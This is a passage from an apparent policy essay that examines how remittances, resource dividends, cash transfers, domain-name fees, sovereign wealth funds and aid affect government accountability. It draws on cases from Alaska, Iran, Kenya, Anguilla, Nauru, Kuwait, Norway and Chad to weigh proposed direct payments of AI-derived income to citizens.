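In the model, it makes no difference whether the money is paid to people or to their government, because the government takes a tenth of everything the country has. The model leaves out the main reasons to think direct payments would be safer, because its government can't hide a transfer from its people, and they can't vote it out or refuse to pay taxes.

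Abdih and colleagues compared 111 countries' average remittances in the 1990s with their corruption in 2000. Countries with more remittances were more corrupt. Since corruption can also drive people to emigrate, the researchers predicted remittances from how much of each country is near the coast, and countries with higher predicted remittances were also more corrupt. But coasts also have ports, which bring trade, customs officials and bribes, so geography may have affected corruption other than through remittances.

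### Do remittances help the opposition?

Protesters may have to pay bus fare and lose a day's wages, and an arrest can leave a family without its main income. *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright, 2018) argues that remittances help opponents of a regime bear these costs. In its data on 102 countries between 1976 and 2010, remittances made protests against the government more likely in autocracies but not in democracies. In 2008 surveys from eight African autocracies, people who received remittances were more likely to protest than people who did not, but only in districts that leaned toward the opposition.

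The contrast between autocracies and democracies is the least secure of these findings. Blackwell's *On Model Dependence in the Estimation of Interactive Effects* uses it to illustrate a common statistical problem. A standard model allows the effect of remittances to differ between the two kinds of regime but assumes that everything else, such as economic growth, has the same effect in both. If growth reduces protest only in autocracies, the estimated effect of remittances can wrongly include that difference. Blackwell and Olson's *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions* (2021) found that the choice of method greatly changed the conclusions about such differences.

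The African surveys don't depend on that comparison, but families that dislike the government may be more likely both to protest and to have sent someone abroad.

Remittances may also weaken a ruling party by making its gifts to voters less valuable. A bag of rice before an election matters less to a family that receives $50 a month from Paris. Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright later found that remittances reduced turnout among poor voters in closely contested African districts, where ruling parties concentrate their gifts. Scholten, a political scientist who analyzed a later round of African surveys, likewise argues that recipients press their interests mainly outside elections.

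These findings are compatible with those on corruption, since the same money might allow officials to steal more and their opponents to protest more. Studies disagree about whether remittances keep dictators in office, but the evidence that they do is weak because it comes from a study that combined remittances with aid. Evidence on what governments do with the savings also conflicts. In 105 developing countries between 1985 and 2008, remittances were associated with more military spending in autocracies and more spending on schools and health in democracies. But Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright found no sign that remittances changed how dictatorships spend money or how much they repress people.

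The political effects of remittances differ widely between countries. In 2016 Gambians abroad helped pay for the campaign that defeated Yahya Jammeh after 22 years in power, although he left only when neighboring countries sent troops. Tajikistan received three times as much in remittances as the Gambia, relative to the size of its economy, but Emomali Rahmon, who had ruled since 1992, had no difficulty staying in office.

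In *Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch on Migration's Potential to Topple Dictatorships* (2022), a Democracy Paradox interview, Wright says that foreign money shifts power toward whoever controls it, whether citizens or governments. Households control remittances more securely than they would control an AI payment. Millions of migrants decide separately whether to send money, so no single decision can cut off a whole country. Migrants also tend to send more when their families are in trouble. A universal AI payment would reach the ruling party's supporters as well as its opponents, so the extra protest found in opposition districts might not appear on the same scale.

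### Alaska's dividend

Every October Alaska pays an equal sum to nearly every resident, including children, from a public fund that grew out of oil revenue. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights for $900 million, more than its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the fund, which receives at least a quarter of mineral royalties and whose principal the legislature cannot spend. Jay Hammond, the governor behind the plan, wanted residents to have a personal reason to protect the fund.

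The fund now holds more than $80 billion and has paid a dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person in recent years. Kaznacheev's *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (2026), a favorable account for the libertarian Cato Institute, credits the dividend with getting Alaskans to monitor how the state handles its oil wealth. Politicians call the dividend the third rail of Alaskan politics. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments didn't reduce overall employment, though part-time work increased slightly.

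Alaskans guard the dividend more closely than they do the state budget. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, two years before the first payment, and has never restored it. When oil prices collapsed after 2014, politicians had to choose between smaller dividends, fewer services and new taxes. Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state supreme court ruled that the legislature did not have to pay the full amount. Mike Dunleavy won the next election promising dividends of about $3,000. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including $130 million for the state university, then reversed much of the cut after residents began a campaign to recall him.

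Since 2018 the legislature has withdrawn about 5 percent of the fund's value each year and divided it between dividends and the budget. For a fund of $80 billion, that is $4 billion. The 2025 dividend paid $1,000 each to a little over 600,000 people, which took only about $0.6 billion. The fund was meant to keep money away from politicians, but most of its income now goes to the government, which levies no income tax and relies on the fund as one of its main sources of revenue.

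Cutting Alaska's dividend works much like a tax, but it falls hardest on the poor. A cut of $1,000 a person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 percent of income for a family earning $40,000 and 1 percent for one earning $400,000. An income tax could raise the same sum mostly from the richer family. That helps explain why many better-off Alaskans prefer a smaller dividend. It also shows how a direct payment can replace the argument over taxes that is supposed to hold a government to account.

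Kaznacheev doesn't think the model suits AI. He argues that oil lies under Alaska and partly belongs to Alaskans, whereas private investment created AI, so its profits are not economic rent. The last step is wrong, because profit can be rent no matter who created its source. But the difference in ownership may matter politically. Alaskans defend their dividend so fiercely partly because they think the oil is theirs. Yelizarova argues that everyone has a similar claim on AI, because companies built it from public data and centuries of shared knowledge. Even if Malawians agreed, they could not vote out an American politician who rejected their claim.

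### Casino money and fuel money

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members part of the profits from its casino. Yelizarova puts the payments at $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year and points out that tribal law protects them, while Alaska can reduce its dividend in any budget crisis. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until they are adults.

Researchers from Duke University happened to begin following a group of children in the area in 1993, a few years before the payments started. Some were Cherokee, and others were neighbors who would never receive the money. In *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), Randall Akee, William Copeland, John Holbein and Emilia Simeonova matched the children and their parents to voting records. The payments did not change how often the parents voted, but they made children from the poorer families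 more likely to vote as adults, which narrowed the gap with children from richer families.

A study of Cherokee children who grew up with a dividend from casino profits is some of the best evidence against the fear that people raised on unearned income lose interest in politics. But it covers only a few hundred children, and they voted in American elections, for governments that the casino's profits don't fund. The study doesn't show whether members watched the tribal government more closely, which also gets part of those profits.

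Iran paid almost its whole population in December 2010. For years the government had sold fuel and bread far below their value. It raised the prices several-fold and gave people cash in return, about $45 a month for each person, or more than a quarter of the median household's income. Officials opened millions of bank accounts and deposited the first payment before the price increase so that people could see the money was there. The country stayed calm at first. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no general tendency for recipients to work less.

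The government had fixed the payment in rials, and inflation then wiped out most of its value. In November 2019 officials raised gasoline prices overnight by at least 50 percent and again promised cash as compensation. This time protests broke out across the country. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and the government shut off the internet for about a week.

Iran's payments never made its rulers depend on taxpayers, because the rulers kept the oil revenue and decided how much cash to hand out. A foreign payer could protect people from inflation by paying in dollars. Iran quickly reached some 70 million people, which suggests that a lack of bank accounts need not delay an AI payment for long, at least where the state wants people to receive it.

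### Experiments in Kenya and Uganda

The longest basic income trial is in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying adults about 75 cents a day in 2018. Researchers including Abhijit Banerjee and Tavneet Suri randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups.

| Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $22 a month, promised for 12 years |
| 80 | About $22 a month for 2 years |
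| 71 | About $500 at once |
| 100 | Nothing |

After about two years, recipients were not working less overall, although many had moved from paid jobs to running small businesses. Those promised 12 years of payments had started more businesses than those promised 2 years, though both groups had received the same amount by then. People evidently take different risks when they trust that the money will keep coming. A payer that might stop at any time would therefore do less good, even in the years when it paid.

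The trial can't show what direct payments do to a national government. It reaches about 20,000 people in a country of more than 50 million, with payments less than a quarter the size of those in the AI 2040 scenario. The Kenyan government had no reason to change its taxes, army or health budget in response. If every Kenyan received the money, ministers might well spend less on rural clinics, as Ahmed's theory predicts.

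*Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (2018), by Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala, examined how a government grant affected recipients' politics. In 2008 Uganda's government invited groups of young people to apply for money to start a trade. It chose 265 of the 535 eligible applications by lottery, paying nearly $400 per group member. Four years later, recipients earned 38 percent more than applicants who lost the lottery. They were no more likely to support the ruling party, and they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition.

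The researchers suggest that some recipients credited someone other than the government. This would have been reasonable, since the World Bank had financed the program. Higher earnings may also have freed people from having to trade their votes for favors, as remittances seem to do.

Payments in Uruguay had the opposite effect. From 2005 to 2007, the government paid poor households a monthly sum, using a score to decide who qualified. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared households just above and below the cut-off and found that those receiving money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favor the government. A one-time grant that raises earnings may make people independent, while a monthly payment gives them a reason to keep its provider in power. An AI payment would be more like Uruguay's, so its political effect would depend heavily on whom people credit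 for it.

Local politicians can get credit for money they had nothing to do with. In Bangladesh, Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak studied a program that subsidized latrines. Villagers who didn't know how beneficiaries were chosen gave local leaders credit for the program. When villagers could see that a public lottery chose the beneficiaries, winners gave the leaders no more credit than losers did. A company could make its payments similarly transparent by announcing a fixed rule and putting its own name on them, though people might then feel loyal to the company.

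### Pay out, then tax back

In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003), Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed paying oil revenue directly to citizens as a remedy for the resource curse. Their example was Nigeria, where income per person was about the same in 2000 as in 1970, despite some $350 billion of oil revenue in between. They attributed this stagnation mainly to waste and corruption.

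Shantayanan Devarajan, then the World Bank's chief economist for Africa, and several co-authors argued that governments should tax back part of the money paid to citizens to fund public services. In *Oil to Cash* (2011), Todd Moss recommended regular, equal and public payments that the state would tax like any other income. To collect this tax, a government must build a tax office and explain to people why it is taking some of their income.

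Paying people directly would help partly because they would know how much their government takes. Gadenne thinks this kind of knowledge partly explains why Brazilian towns spent taxes better than grants. If $600 per inhabitant went to people in Malawi first, a government that wanted $240 of it for services would have to tax it openly at 40 percent.

Paying citizens and then taxing some of the money back adds administrative costs. If delivering a $600 payment costs 3 percent of its value, or $18, and collecting $240 in tax costs 10 percent of the amount raised, or $24, the total is $42, or 7 percent of the payment. These figures are invented but not unreasonable. On them, the plan is worth the expense if it prevents officials from stealing or wasting more than 7 percent of the transfer, and many oil states lose far more than that.

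Rulers have to agree before oil money can go to citizens, because they already control it, and few have agreed. AI payments could avoid this problem because the payer could send them directly to people from the start. A hostile government could still block them. During the war in Tigray, which began in 2020, Ethiopia's government cut the region off from banks and telephones for long periods, and relatives abroad could not get money to people who were going hungry. A ruler might do the same to any district that voted for the opposition.

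The government could also gain control of the money by less dramatic methods, such as making recipients register with the ruling party or taxing the payment at 90 percent. People outside government could steal it too. In 2022, people in eastern Congo, including some GiveDirectly staff, stole about $900,000 of the charity's payments by controlling the recipients' SIM cards.

In democracies, the more likely problem is that politicians won't tax enough. Alaska pays residents a share of its oil money but hasn't taxed their income for more than forty years. In Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed by promising every citizen around $1,000 from future mining revenue. The government then paid out more than it could afford and had to stop universal payments in 2012. If the payments came from abroad, politicians would not be tempted to promise bigger ones, but candidates could still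 compete by promising not to tax the money.

A government that doesn't tax the payments cannot provide things that people can't buy individually. Suppose a road costs $1 million and is worth $150 to each of 10,000 villagers. Building it would cost each of them $100 and leave them $500,000 better off in total, but any villager who refuses to pay can still use the road. If enough of them refuse, nobody builds it, however much cash they have. The same is true of clean air, courts and stopping an epidemic. Abdih and colleagues point out that remittances already go straight to households, yet they find that remittances are associated with worse government, so paying people directly may not be enough. But remittances usually escape tax, so this evidence doesn't test what happens when a government taxes the payments.

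## Countries that already live on income from abroad

The government of Anguilla, a British territory of about 16,000 people in the Caribbean, gets around two-fifths of its revenue from the AI boom, because companies worldwide pay for web addresses ending in .ai, its internet country code. Several countries have lived on foreign income for much longer, from fishing licenses, phosphate, foreign shares or taxes on multinational companies. Unlike the experiments and town budgets, their histories show what governments have done with such money over decades.

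### Anguilla's web addresses

An address on .ai, Anguilla's internet domain, costs $140 for two years, according to the IMF's *An AI-Powered Boost to Anguilla's Revenues* (2024). Running the registry costs little and needs few people in Anguilla, so most of the fee is external rent. The rent is for the name, so Anguilla would collect it even if every AI company lost money, as long as investors kept funding new ones.

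The table uses figures from Anguilla Focus' *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* and its *.ai revenue on course to surpass 2025* (2026). One US dollar is worth 2.70 East Caribbean dollars (EC$).

| Period | Receipts from .ai | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EC$87 million | $32 million |
| 2024 | EC$104 million | $39 million |
| 2025 | EC$230 million | $85 million |
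| January–June 2026 | EC$197 million | $73 million |

These fees supplied about 5 percent of government revenue before the boom and just over 20 percent in 2023. The government then expected them to settle at around 15 percent, but they reached 41 percent of forecast revenue in 2025, just past the conventional threshold for a rentier state. If fee income in the second half of 2026 matched the first half, and other revenue came in as budgeted, the share for 2026 would be about 55 percent.

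The windfall has already affected taxes. Anguilla adopted its goods and services tax (GST) under pressure from Britain. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Anguilla United Front government agreed to introduce the tax in return for just under EC$100 million of British aid, according to The Anguillian, a local weekly newspaper. The opposition won that year's election after promising not to impose the tax, but then told voters it had to go ahead because the aid depended on it. Opponents of the tax marched on the premier's office (*GST Protest March to Premier's Office*, The Anguillian, 2022). The United Front returned to power in February 2025 promising "GST Relief".

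From August 2025 Anguilla's new government removed the 13 percent goods and services tax (GST) from goods but kept it on services, and charged importers 9 percent instead. Consultants expected revenue to fall by 21 percent, The Anguillian reports in *Premier and Minister of Finance Says GST Relief to Be Implemented* (2025). The premier, Cora Richardson-Hodge, said this would not affect public services at all. The previous government had also cut taxes, and one of its members claimed in the House debate that those cuts had cost EC$42 million, according to *Anguilla United Front's Administration GST Relief Bills Passed in House* (2025).

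Unlike British aid, the domain money came with no demand to tax people. Once it was large enough, both parties cut taxes. But Anguilla still relies on taxes far more than a typical oil state does. The Government of Anguilla's *2026 Budget Address* (2025) puts tax revenue at EC$289 million for 2025, nearly a fifth of GDP, and forecasts only slightly less for 2026. The unpopular tax also dominated two elections, much as the theory of the tax bargain would predict. In 2025 the two main parties finished 111 votes apart. That year, .ai brought in about $6,800 per registered voter.

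Some of the money has gone into savings. The government expected to end 2025 with a surplus of EC$127 million before debt repayments, and public debt fell from 24 to 20 percent of GDP. For 2026 it planned to raise day-to-day spending by 18 percent and capital spending by 80 percent, including EC$87 million for the airport, and to draw EC$73 million from its reserves. It may not need the reserves, because at the pace of early 2026 the domain would bring in more than enough to cover the gap. *Plans for Anguilla's first sovereign wealth fund move into law-drafting phase* (Anguilla Focus, 2026) reports that the government was still drafting the law for the fund in July 2026.

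Anguilla's citizens can follow the income from .ai domain names fairly well, since ministers announce the receipts and the finance ministry gave the newspaper monthly totals. But in the budget speech, the premier put .ai at "nearly forty percent of total non-tax revenue", which would be about EC$108 million. Actual receipts came to 85 percent of forecast non-tax revenue. The premier had probably confused non-tax revenue with all revenue, but a listener would have thought Anguilla less than half as dependent on .ai as it was.

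More than a million .ai addresses are in use, so no single customer can threaten Anguilla, but a change in fashion can. *The AI Boom Is Funding a Caribbean Island* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 28 percent of new technology startups use .ai, according to the American company that runs the registry, but startups could choose another ending. When President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in 2026, people rushed to buy addresses ending in .si, Slovenia's code. *Trump's AI rename sends Slovenia's .si domains to 20,000 in a day* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new registrations went from fewer than 2,000 in August to 46,066 in a month. Many of the buyers were speculators, and there is no sign yet that Anguilla has lost much by it.

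### Tuvalu and Nauru

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, found out in the 1990s that television companies would pay to use its internet country code, .tv. It licensed the code to an American company in a deal worth up to $50 million over 12 years, and used some of the early money to join the United Nations. The current operator, GoDaddy, reportedly pays about $10 million a year, roughly a sixth of Tuvalu's GDP. For most of this time Tuvalu received a largely fixed payment, so it gained little when online video took off. Anguilla kept most of each registration fee for its .ai addresses, and therefore gained much more from the AI boom.

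Fishing licenses earn Tuvalu more than its .tv internet domain does, and in most recent years more than all its taxes. Tuvalu is one of eight Pacific countries that control much of the world's best tuna fishing waters. They used to sell access separately and cheaply. After they agreed to limit the number of fishing days and set a minimum price, now $8,000 a day, their combined income from access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million before the pandemic. Small countries could also try to bargain jointly with AI companies, for instance over local taxes. But fishing fleets have few other places to catch so much tuna, whereas an AI company could easily do without its customers in Tuvalu.

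Tuvalu has put part of its income into a trust fund it set up with foreign donors in 1987. Its voters regularly remove their leaders, and in January 2024 the prime minister lost his own seat. Most formal jobs are in the public sector, though, so a large share of voters work for the government they are judging.

Nauru grew rich from phosphate and then lost the money. The island, which covers eight square miles, took over its phosphate mines after independence in 1968, and by the mid-1970s its people had one of the highest average incomes in the world. They paid no income tax, and the state provided jobs and housing and paid for medical treatment abroad. It also put some of the phosphate money into a trust to provide income after the deposits ran out. At its peak around 1990, the trust held more than A$1 billion, or over A$100,000 for each citizen.

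Ministers then spent and borrowed against it. They bought hotels and a Melbourne office tower, ran an airline with several jets for a population of a few thousand, and backed a musical about Leonardo da Vinci that failed in London in 1993. Advisers cheated them more than once. Citizens rarely saw proper accounts. When phosphate income collapsed, the government borrowed more to keep paying salaries, and in 2004 creditors took the Melbourne tower and other properties. The national bank had run out of cash, so many people lost their savings.

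Elections didn't stop Nauru from running down its fund. They were held on schedule, and parliament removed presidents so often that two men, René Harris and Bernard Dowiyogo, repeatedly replaced each other between 1999 and 2003. A president who may last only a few months has little reason to protect a fund for the next generation. Nauruans also had no taxes to complain about, and most seem to have learned how little was left only when wages stopped.

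Nauru's next source of external rent was Australia. From 2001 to 2008, and again from 2012, Australia paid Nauru to hold asylum seekers who had tried to reach Australia by boat. At times, the resulting visa fees, taxes on contractors and direct payments have made up more than half of the government's revenue. In 2014 the government expelled its only magistrate, barred the chief justice from returning, suspended several opposition members of parliament and raised the visa fee for foreign journalists to A$8,000. New Zealand suspended its aid to Nauru's courts the following year. Australia said little in public. It needed the camp, so it had a reason to overlook how the government behaved, as did those who paid Mobutu's government in Zaire.

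Nauru has since become more useful to Australia. Under a treaty signed in December 2024, Australia gives it A$100 million of budget support over five years and can veto its agreements with other countries on security, banking and telecommunications. In 2025 Australia also agreed to pay Nauru A$408 million upfront and about A$70 million a year to take in people Australia wanted to deport. The first payment came to about A$34,000 per Nauruan. Voters could still act against their rulers, and in 2019 the president who had overseen the 2014 crackdown lost his seat. The government also began to tax wages in 2014, starting mainly with foreigners and high earners, after more than forty years without an income tax.

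### Kuwait and Norway live on shares

Kuwait began investing oil money abroad in 1953, and from 1976 it put at least a tenth of state revenue each year into a Future Generations Fund. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, the state could live on these investments, which in some years earned it more than oil did.

When Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia and lost its oil wells and everyone it could have taxed. It kept its foreign shares and bank accounts because the United States, Britain and others froze them to keep them from Iraq and let the exiled government use them. From a hotel in Taif, the government supported Kuwaitis abroad and helped finance the war that restored it, including about $16 billion for the United States. A government with a large portfolio of AI shares could likewise lose control of its country and remain solvent, provided that the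 United States still recognized it as the owner.

Kuwait's government in exile could not ignore its citizens, even though it needed nothing from those at home, because it had to show its allies that Kuwaitis wanted it back. In October 1990 it gathered about a thousand prominent citizens in Jeddah, where opposition figures got the crown prince to promise a return to the 1962 constitution. The ruler had suspended parliament in 1986, and Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. Its members investigated billions of dollars of losses on investments in Spain and passed a law requiring regular reports on the state's investments.

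Kuwait no longer has the active parliament that Gray pointed to. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis still pay no income tax. Oil supplies about 85 percent of the revenue in the ordinary budget, which excludes the Future Generations Fund's income. Outside estimates now put Kuwait's foreign investments at around $1 trillion. A 5 percent return would bring in $50 billion a year, about as much as the budget expects from oil. The law forbids officials to publish details of the fund, and with parliament closed, no elected body is checking it.

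Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner, or $2.1 trillion, at the end of 2025. Investment returns account for more than half of that value, though people think of the fund as oil money. It is invested entirely outside Norway, and anyone can look up each company it owns shares in. The government takes about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which pays for around a quarter of its spending.

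The seven largest American technology companies make up roughly 15 percent of the fund. Since the fund pays for 25 percent of Norwegian public spending, about 4 percent of that spending depends on their shares. Only part of their profit comes from AI, so the amount that depends on AI rents is smaller. A crash would hurt the budget more than the loss of those seven firms alone, because other shares would fall with them. In 2025 the fund's managers estimated that a severe correction in AI stocks could wipe out about a third of the fund's value. If the government kept withdrawing the same percentage of the fund, it would then lose more than 8 percent of its budget.

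Norwegians have kept paying high taxes, which bring in around 40 percent of GDP, and the 2025 election campaign was partly about the wealth tax. The fund hasn't visibly weakened Norway's democracy, but its size has begun to limit what the country does abroad. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli army used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the US State Department objected. That November parliament suspended the ethical rules behind such sales, after finance minister Jens Stoltenberg warned that they might force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest technology companies, some of which supply Israel. Norway temporarily loosened its principles rather than risk that part of its income. If a rich country with a long democratic history does this over 4 percent of its budget, a poor country that relied on the same companies for half of its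 budget would probably compromise further.

### Ireland's few large taxpayers

Ireland receives its share of American technology profits as tax. In 2024, companies paid it about €28 billion in corporation tax, excluding a one-time payment from Apple. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent watchdog, calculated that three companies paid 46 percent of this, or about €13 billion. The three are reportedly Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly. Their payments made up 13 percent of all the tax Ireland collected, and those of all foreign-owned companies together made up close to a quarter.

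Ireland isn't a rentier state in Beblawi's sense, because foreign companies employ hundreds of thousands of people there. But much of the tax these companies pay has little to do with their employees' work in Ireland. The companies owe it because they hold patents and software rights in Ireland and book profits there from sales in other countries. When a French firm subscribes to Microsoft's AI services, some of the rent may end up in the Irish budget.

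At the end of 2025 the council warned that the government was raising spending too fast and repeatedly exceeding its own plans. On official forecasts, the 2026 surplus would be a deficit of more than €10 billion without the part of corporation tax that the country's own economy doesn't explain. The government has put some of the money into two savings funds and used some for tax cuts, including a lower sales tax for restaurants from July 2026. It made a similar mistake in the 2000s, when it came to rely on taxes from a property boom. When the boom ended, total tax receipts fell by about a third in three years.

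Bates and Lien predicted that governments would give most weight to taxpayers who can leave. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion of unpaid tax from Apple, a sum equal to the annual cost of Ireland's health service at the time. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money because it feared damaging its reputation with other multinationals. It accepted the money only after losing the final appeal in September 2024. Irish voters pay substantial taxes and can change their government, but neither of the parties leading the government wanted the money.

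### Islands that live on migration and aid

In 1985 Geoff Bertram and Ray Watters, researchers in New Zealand, described a kind of economy they had found in the Cook Islands, Niue, Tokelau, Kiribati and Tuvalu. They called it MIRAB, for migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Young people leave to work in a richer country and send money home. Foreign governments give aid to the island's government, which uses it to employ many of those who stay. Households then spend the remittances and government wages on imports.

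Suppose an island exports goods worth 5, imports goods worth 45, and receives 12 in remittances and 28 in aid. Bertram and Watters reasoned that the remittances and aid let the island import 40 more than it exports, whereas an economist trained on larger countries would see a deficit and recommend growing more coconuts. Exports are low partly because a government job pays better than drying coconut. In Bertram and Watters' view, imports would have to fall if aid stopped, but there is no imbalance to correct while it continues.

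They thought such an economy could last for generations and that plans to make the islands self-sufficient were a mistake. They have mostly been right about aid, which has continued despite many predictions that it would end. But some islands have lost much of their population. Niue had about 5,000 residents in the 1960s and has around 1,700 now, while many times that number of Niueans live in New Zealand. The Cook Islands, by contrast, now earn most of their living from tourists.

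An AI payment could replace both the remittances and the aid without anyone having to leave. But the island money has been reliable because migrants send it to their own families and because New Zealand has constitutional ties to three of the five territories that Bertram and Watters studied. A company in California would have neither family nor constitutional ties to Kiribati.

### Why are so many of these islands democracies?

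Rulers can remain accountable even when their countries depend on money from abroad. Among the Pacific countries that do, Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, classes Tuvalu, Kiribati, Nauru, Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands as free. Greenland, which gets half its revenue from Denmark, also has competitive elections. Researchers usually attribute this to the islands' size, their colonial history, their people's freedom to leave, or the protection of a larger country. The table compares these features in four of the islands and in three other small countries with large incomes from abroad.

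| Country | Citizens, roughly | Elected legislature before independence | Route to a richer country | Army | Free national elections now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | Yes | Yes, to Australia since 2024 | No | Yes |
| Nauru | 12,000 | Yes | Very limited | No | Yes |
| Marshall Islands | 42,000 | Yes | Yes, to the United States | No | Yes |
| Kiribati | 130,000 | Yes | Limited | No | Yes |
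| Tonga | 100,000 | Mostly nobles and royal appointees | Limited, but many have left | Yes | Yes, since 2010, though nobles keep reserved seats |
| Brunei | 350,000 | Only briefly, in 1962 | No | Yes | No |
| Kuwait | 1.5 million | No | No | Yes | No parliament since 2024 |

**Small size.** In Nauru a member of parliament represents only about 400 voters, so a minister who steals will regularly meet the people he stole from. Jack Corbett and Wouter Veenendaal studied 39 small states for *Democracy in Small States* (2018). They found that this closeness helps keep politics competitive, but also lets politicians trade jobs and favors for votes and makes it hard for officials to refuse a relative. That fits Nauru, which had both elections and ruinous government. But small size can't be enough to keep politics competitive, because Brunei has fewer people than many cities and its sultans have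 ruled by emergency powers since 1962. Tonga is also small, and its king chose most of the cabinet until 2010.

**Colonial inheritance.** Tuvalu, Kiribati and Nauru all elected legislatures before they became independent, and before most of their outside income arrived. In Brunei and Kuwait, Britain protected a ruling family and left it largely in charge at home. Tonga's monarchy also survived under British protection, and the country became democratic late, even though its population is similar to Kiribati's and it depends even more on remittances. Colonial history fits the seven countries better than size does. It is also the most discouraging explanation for any state that has weak elections when AI money arrives, because a state can't change its history.

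**Freedom to leave.** Rulers may behave better if their people can move away. In 2025 more than four-fifths of Tuvaluans entered a ballot for 280 Australian residence permits, so the threat of departure is real there. But emigration also removes the people most likely to organize an opposition. Nor does democracy require easy emigration, since Kiribati has stayed democratic for over forty years although its citizens have few places to go. Being able to leave might still limit how badly a government behaves. Nauru's people had hardly any way to leave, and its government was the worst of the four islands'.

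**Outside protection.** None of the four islands has an army, because each expects outside help if attacked, so no general can seize power and rulers can't spend a windfall on soldiers. Fiji, a nearby country that does have an army, has had four coups since 1987 while receiving much less outside income for its size. A protector may also intervene directly. Britain suspended self-government in the Turks and Caicos Islands from 2009 to 2012 after an inquiry found signs of systemic corruption. It could do the same in Anguilla, whose borrowing it also limits. But protection helps whichever regime the protector prefers. American troops restored Kuwait's ruling family to power, and British-led Gurkhas have been stationed in Brunei since the 1960s.

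In this table, the lack of an army separates the democracies from the rest almost perfectly, but seven countries are far too few to establish a cause. A small former colony with a protector is also likely to have elections, a way for its people to emigrate and no army all at once, so comparing such countries cannot show which of these features matters. It is equally possible that the outside money does harm everywhere and that these islands would be even better governed without it.

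Kiribati and Nauru are a fairer comparison. Both are tiny Pacific states that mined phosphate and then had to live on what they had saved. Kiribati's fund, which its British administrators started in 1956, survived the end of mining in 1979 and now holds more than A$1 billion, whereas Nauru went bankrupt. But Nauru had many times more phosphate money per person, so the difference could come from the rules of the two funds, the greater temptation in Nauru, or a few bad ministers. The evidence is also skewed because people write about failures like Nauru and successes like Norway, while countries with middling results get little attention.

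Anguilla has received large sums from abroad for only about three years, too short a time for its tax office to decay or for voters to become unused to taxes. Malawi's advantages and risks would differ from those of any of the islands. It has more than 20 million people and an army, and its citizens have no right to settle in a richer country. Its courts and voters have removed presidents without any foreign protector, but none of those presidents controlled a payment larger than the whole economy.

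## Rules meant to keep outside income from weakening government

Nauru and Kiribati both saved phosphate money, but only Kiribati still has its fund. Lenders and new governments have since tried to write rules that would hold even when politicians wanted to break them. Chad and Timor-Leste adopted two of the strictest sets before most of their oil money arrived. Chad's rulers rewrote theirs within about two years, and Timor-Leste's parliament has used an exception in its rules almost every year.

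### Chad's locked account

In the 1990s, a group of companies led by Exxon wanted to pump oil in southern Chad and pipe it across Cameroon to the coast. The companies and their banks would go ahead only if an international development lender joined them. This let the World Bank Group set conditions for Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world, even though it provided only about 5 percent of the project's eventual cost. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) describes the sequence of events.

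1. In 1999 Chad passed a law on how to use the revenue. The companies would pay the government's royalties and dividends into an account in London. Of every $100 in royalties, $10 would go to a Future Generations Fund, $4.50 to the oil region, $72 to priority sectors such as health, schools and roads, and $13.50 to the general budget. A nine-member committee, four of them from civil society, would approve the spending.
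2. In 2000 the Bank approved its loans. Within months Chad spent much of a $25 million bonus from the companies on military equipment, and said that the agreement didn't cover the bonus.
3. Oil money began to flow in late 2003, sooner than expected, and high prices made it far larger. In 2005 Chad asked to loosen the law, and the Bank urged it to wait. On December 29 Chad changed the law anyway. It abolished the Future Generations Fund, used the $36 million in it to cover the deficit, and made security a priority sector.
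4. A week later, in January 2006, the Bank suspended its lending to Chad and froze the London account. For a time the oil companies also stopped paying into the account, at the government's request.
5. In July 2006 the two sides made a new deal. The Bank accepted the end of the fund, and Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, not counting security. In 2007 it spent about 58 percent, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.
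6. In September 2008 Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million at the Bank's request, and the Bank left the country's oil sector.

The Bank lost its leverage once the companies had built the pipeline. Chad's annual revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, so the final repayment was less than two weeks' revenue. Rebels also attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008, and the government had little reason to save for future generations while it was fighting to survive.

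The evaluators blame the failure mainly on Chad's lack of commitment and doubt that any other design would have worked. Their office is part of the Bank and so has some interest in that conclusion, though it also rated the Bank's performance "moderately unsatisfactory". Before any oil flowed, the Bretton Woods Project's *Chad Cameroon oil and poverty reduction don't mix* (2003) warned that the project's seven levels of monitoring were either ineffective or unable to enforce their recommendations.

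Chad probably did spend more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. But the targets measured only how much the government spent. Officials awarded large contracts without competition, and some new facilities could not operate because nobody had budgeted for their running costs. By 2007 Chad had declined on every major indicator of governance. The evaluators suggest that a target range, with stricter reviews as the shortfall grew, might have been better than a single pass-or-fail number.

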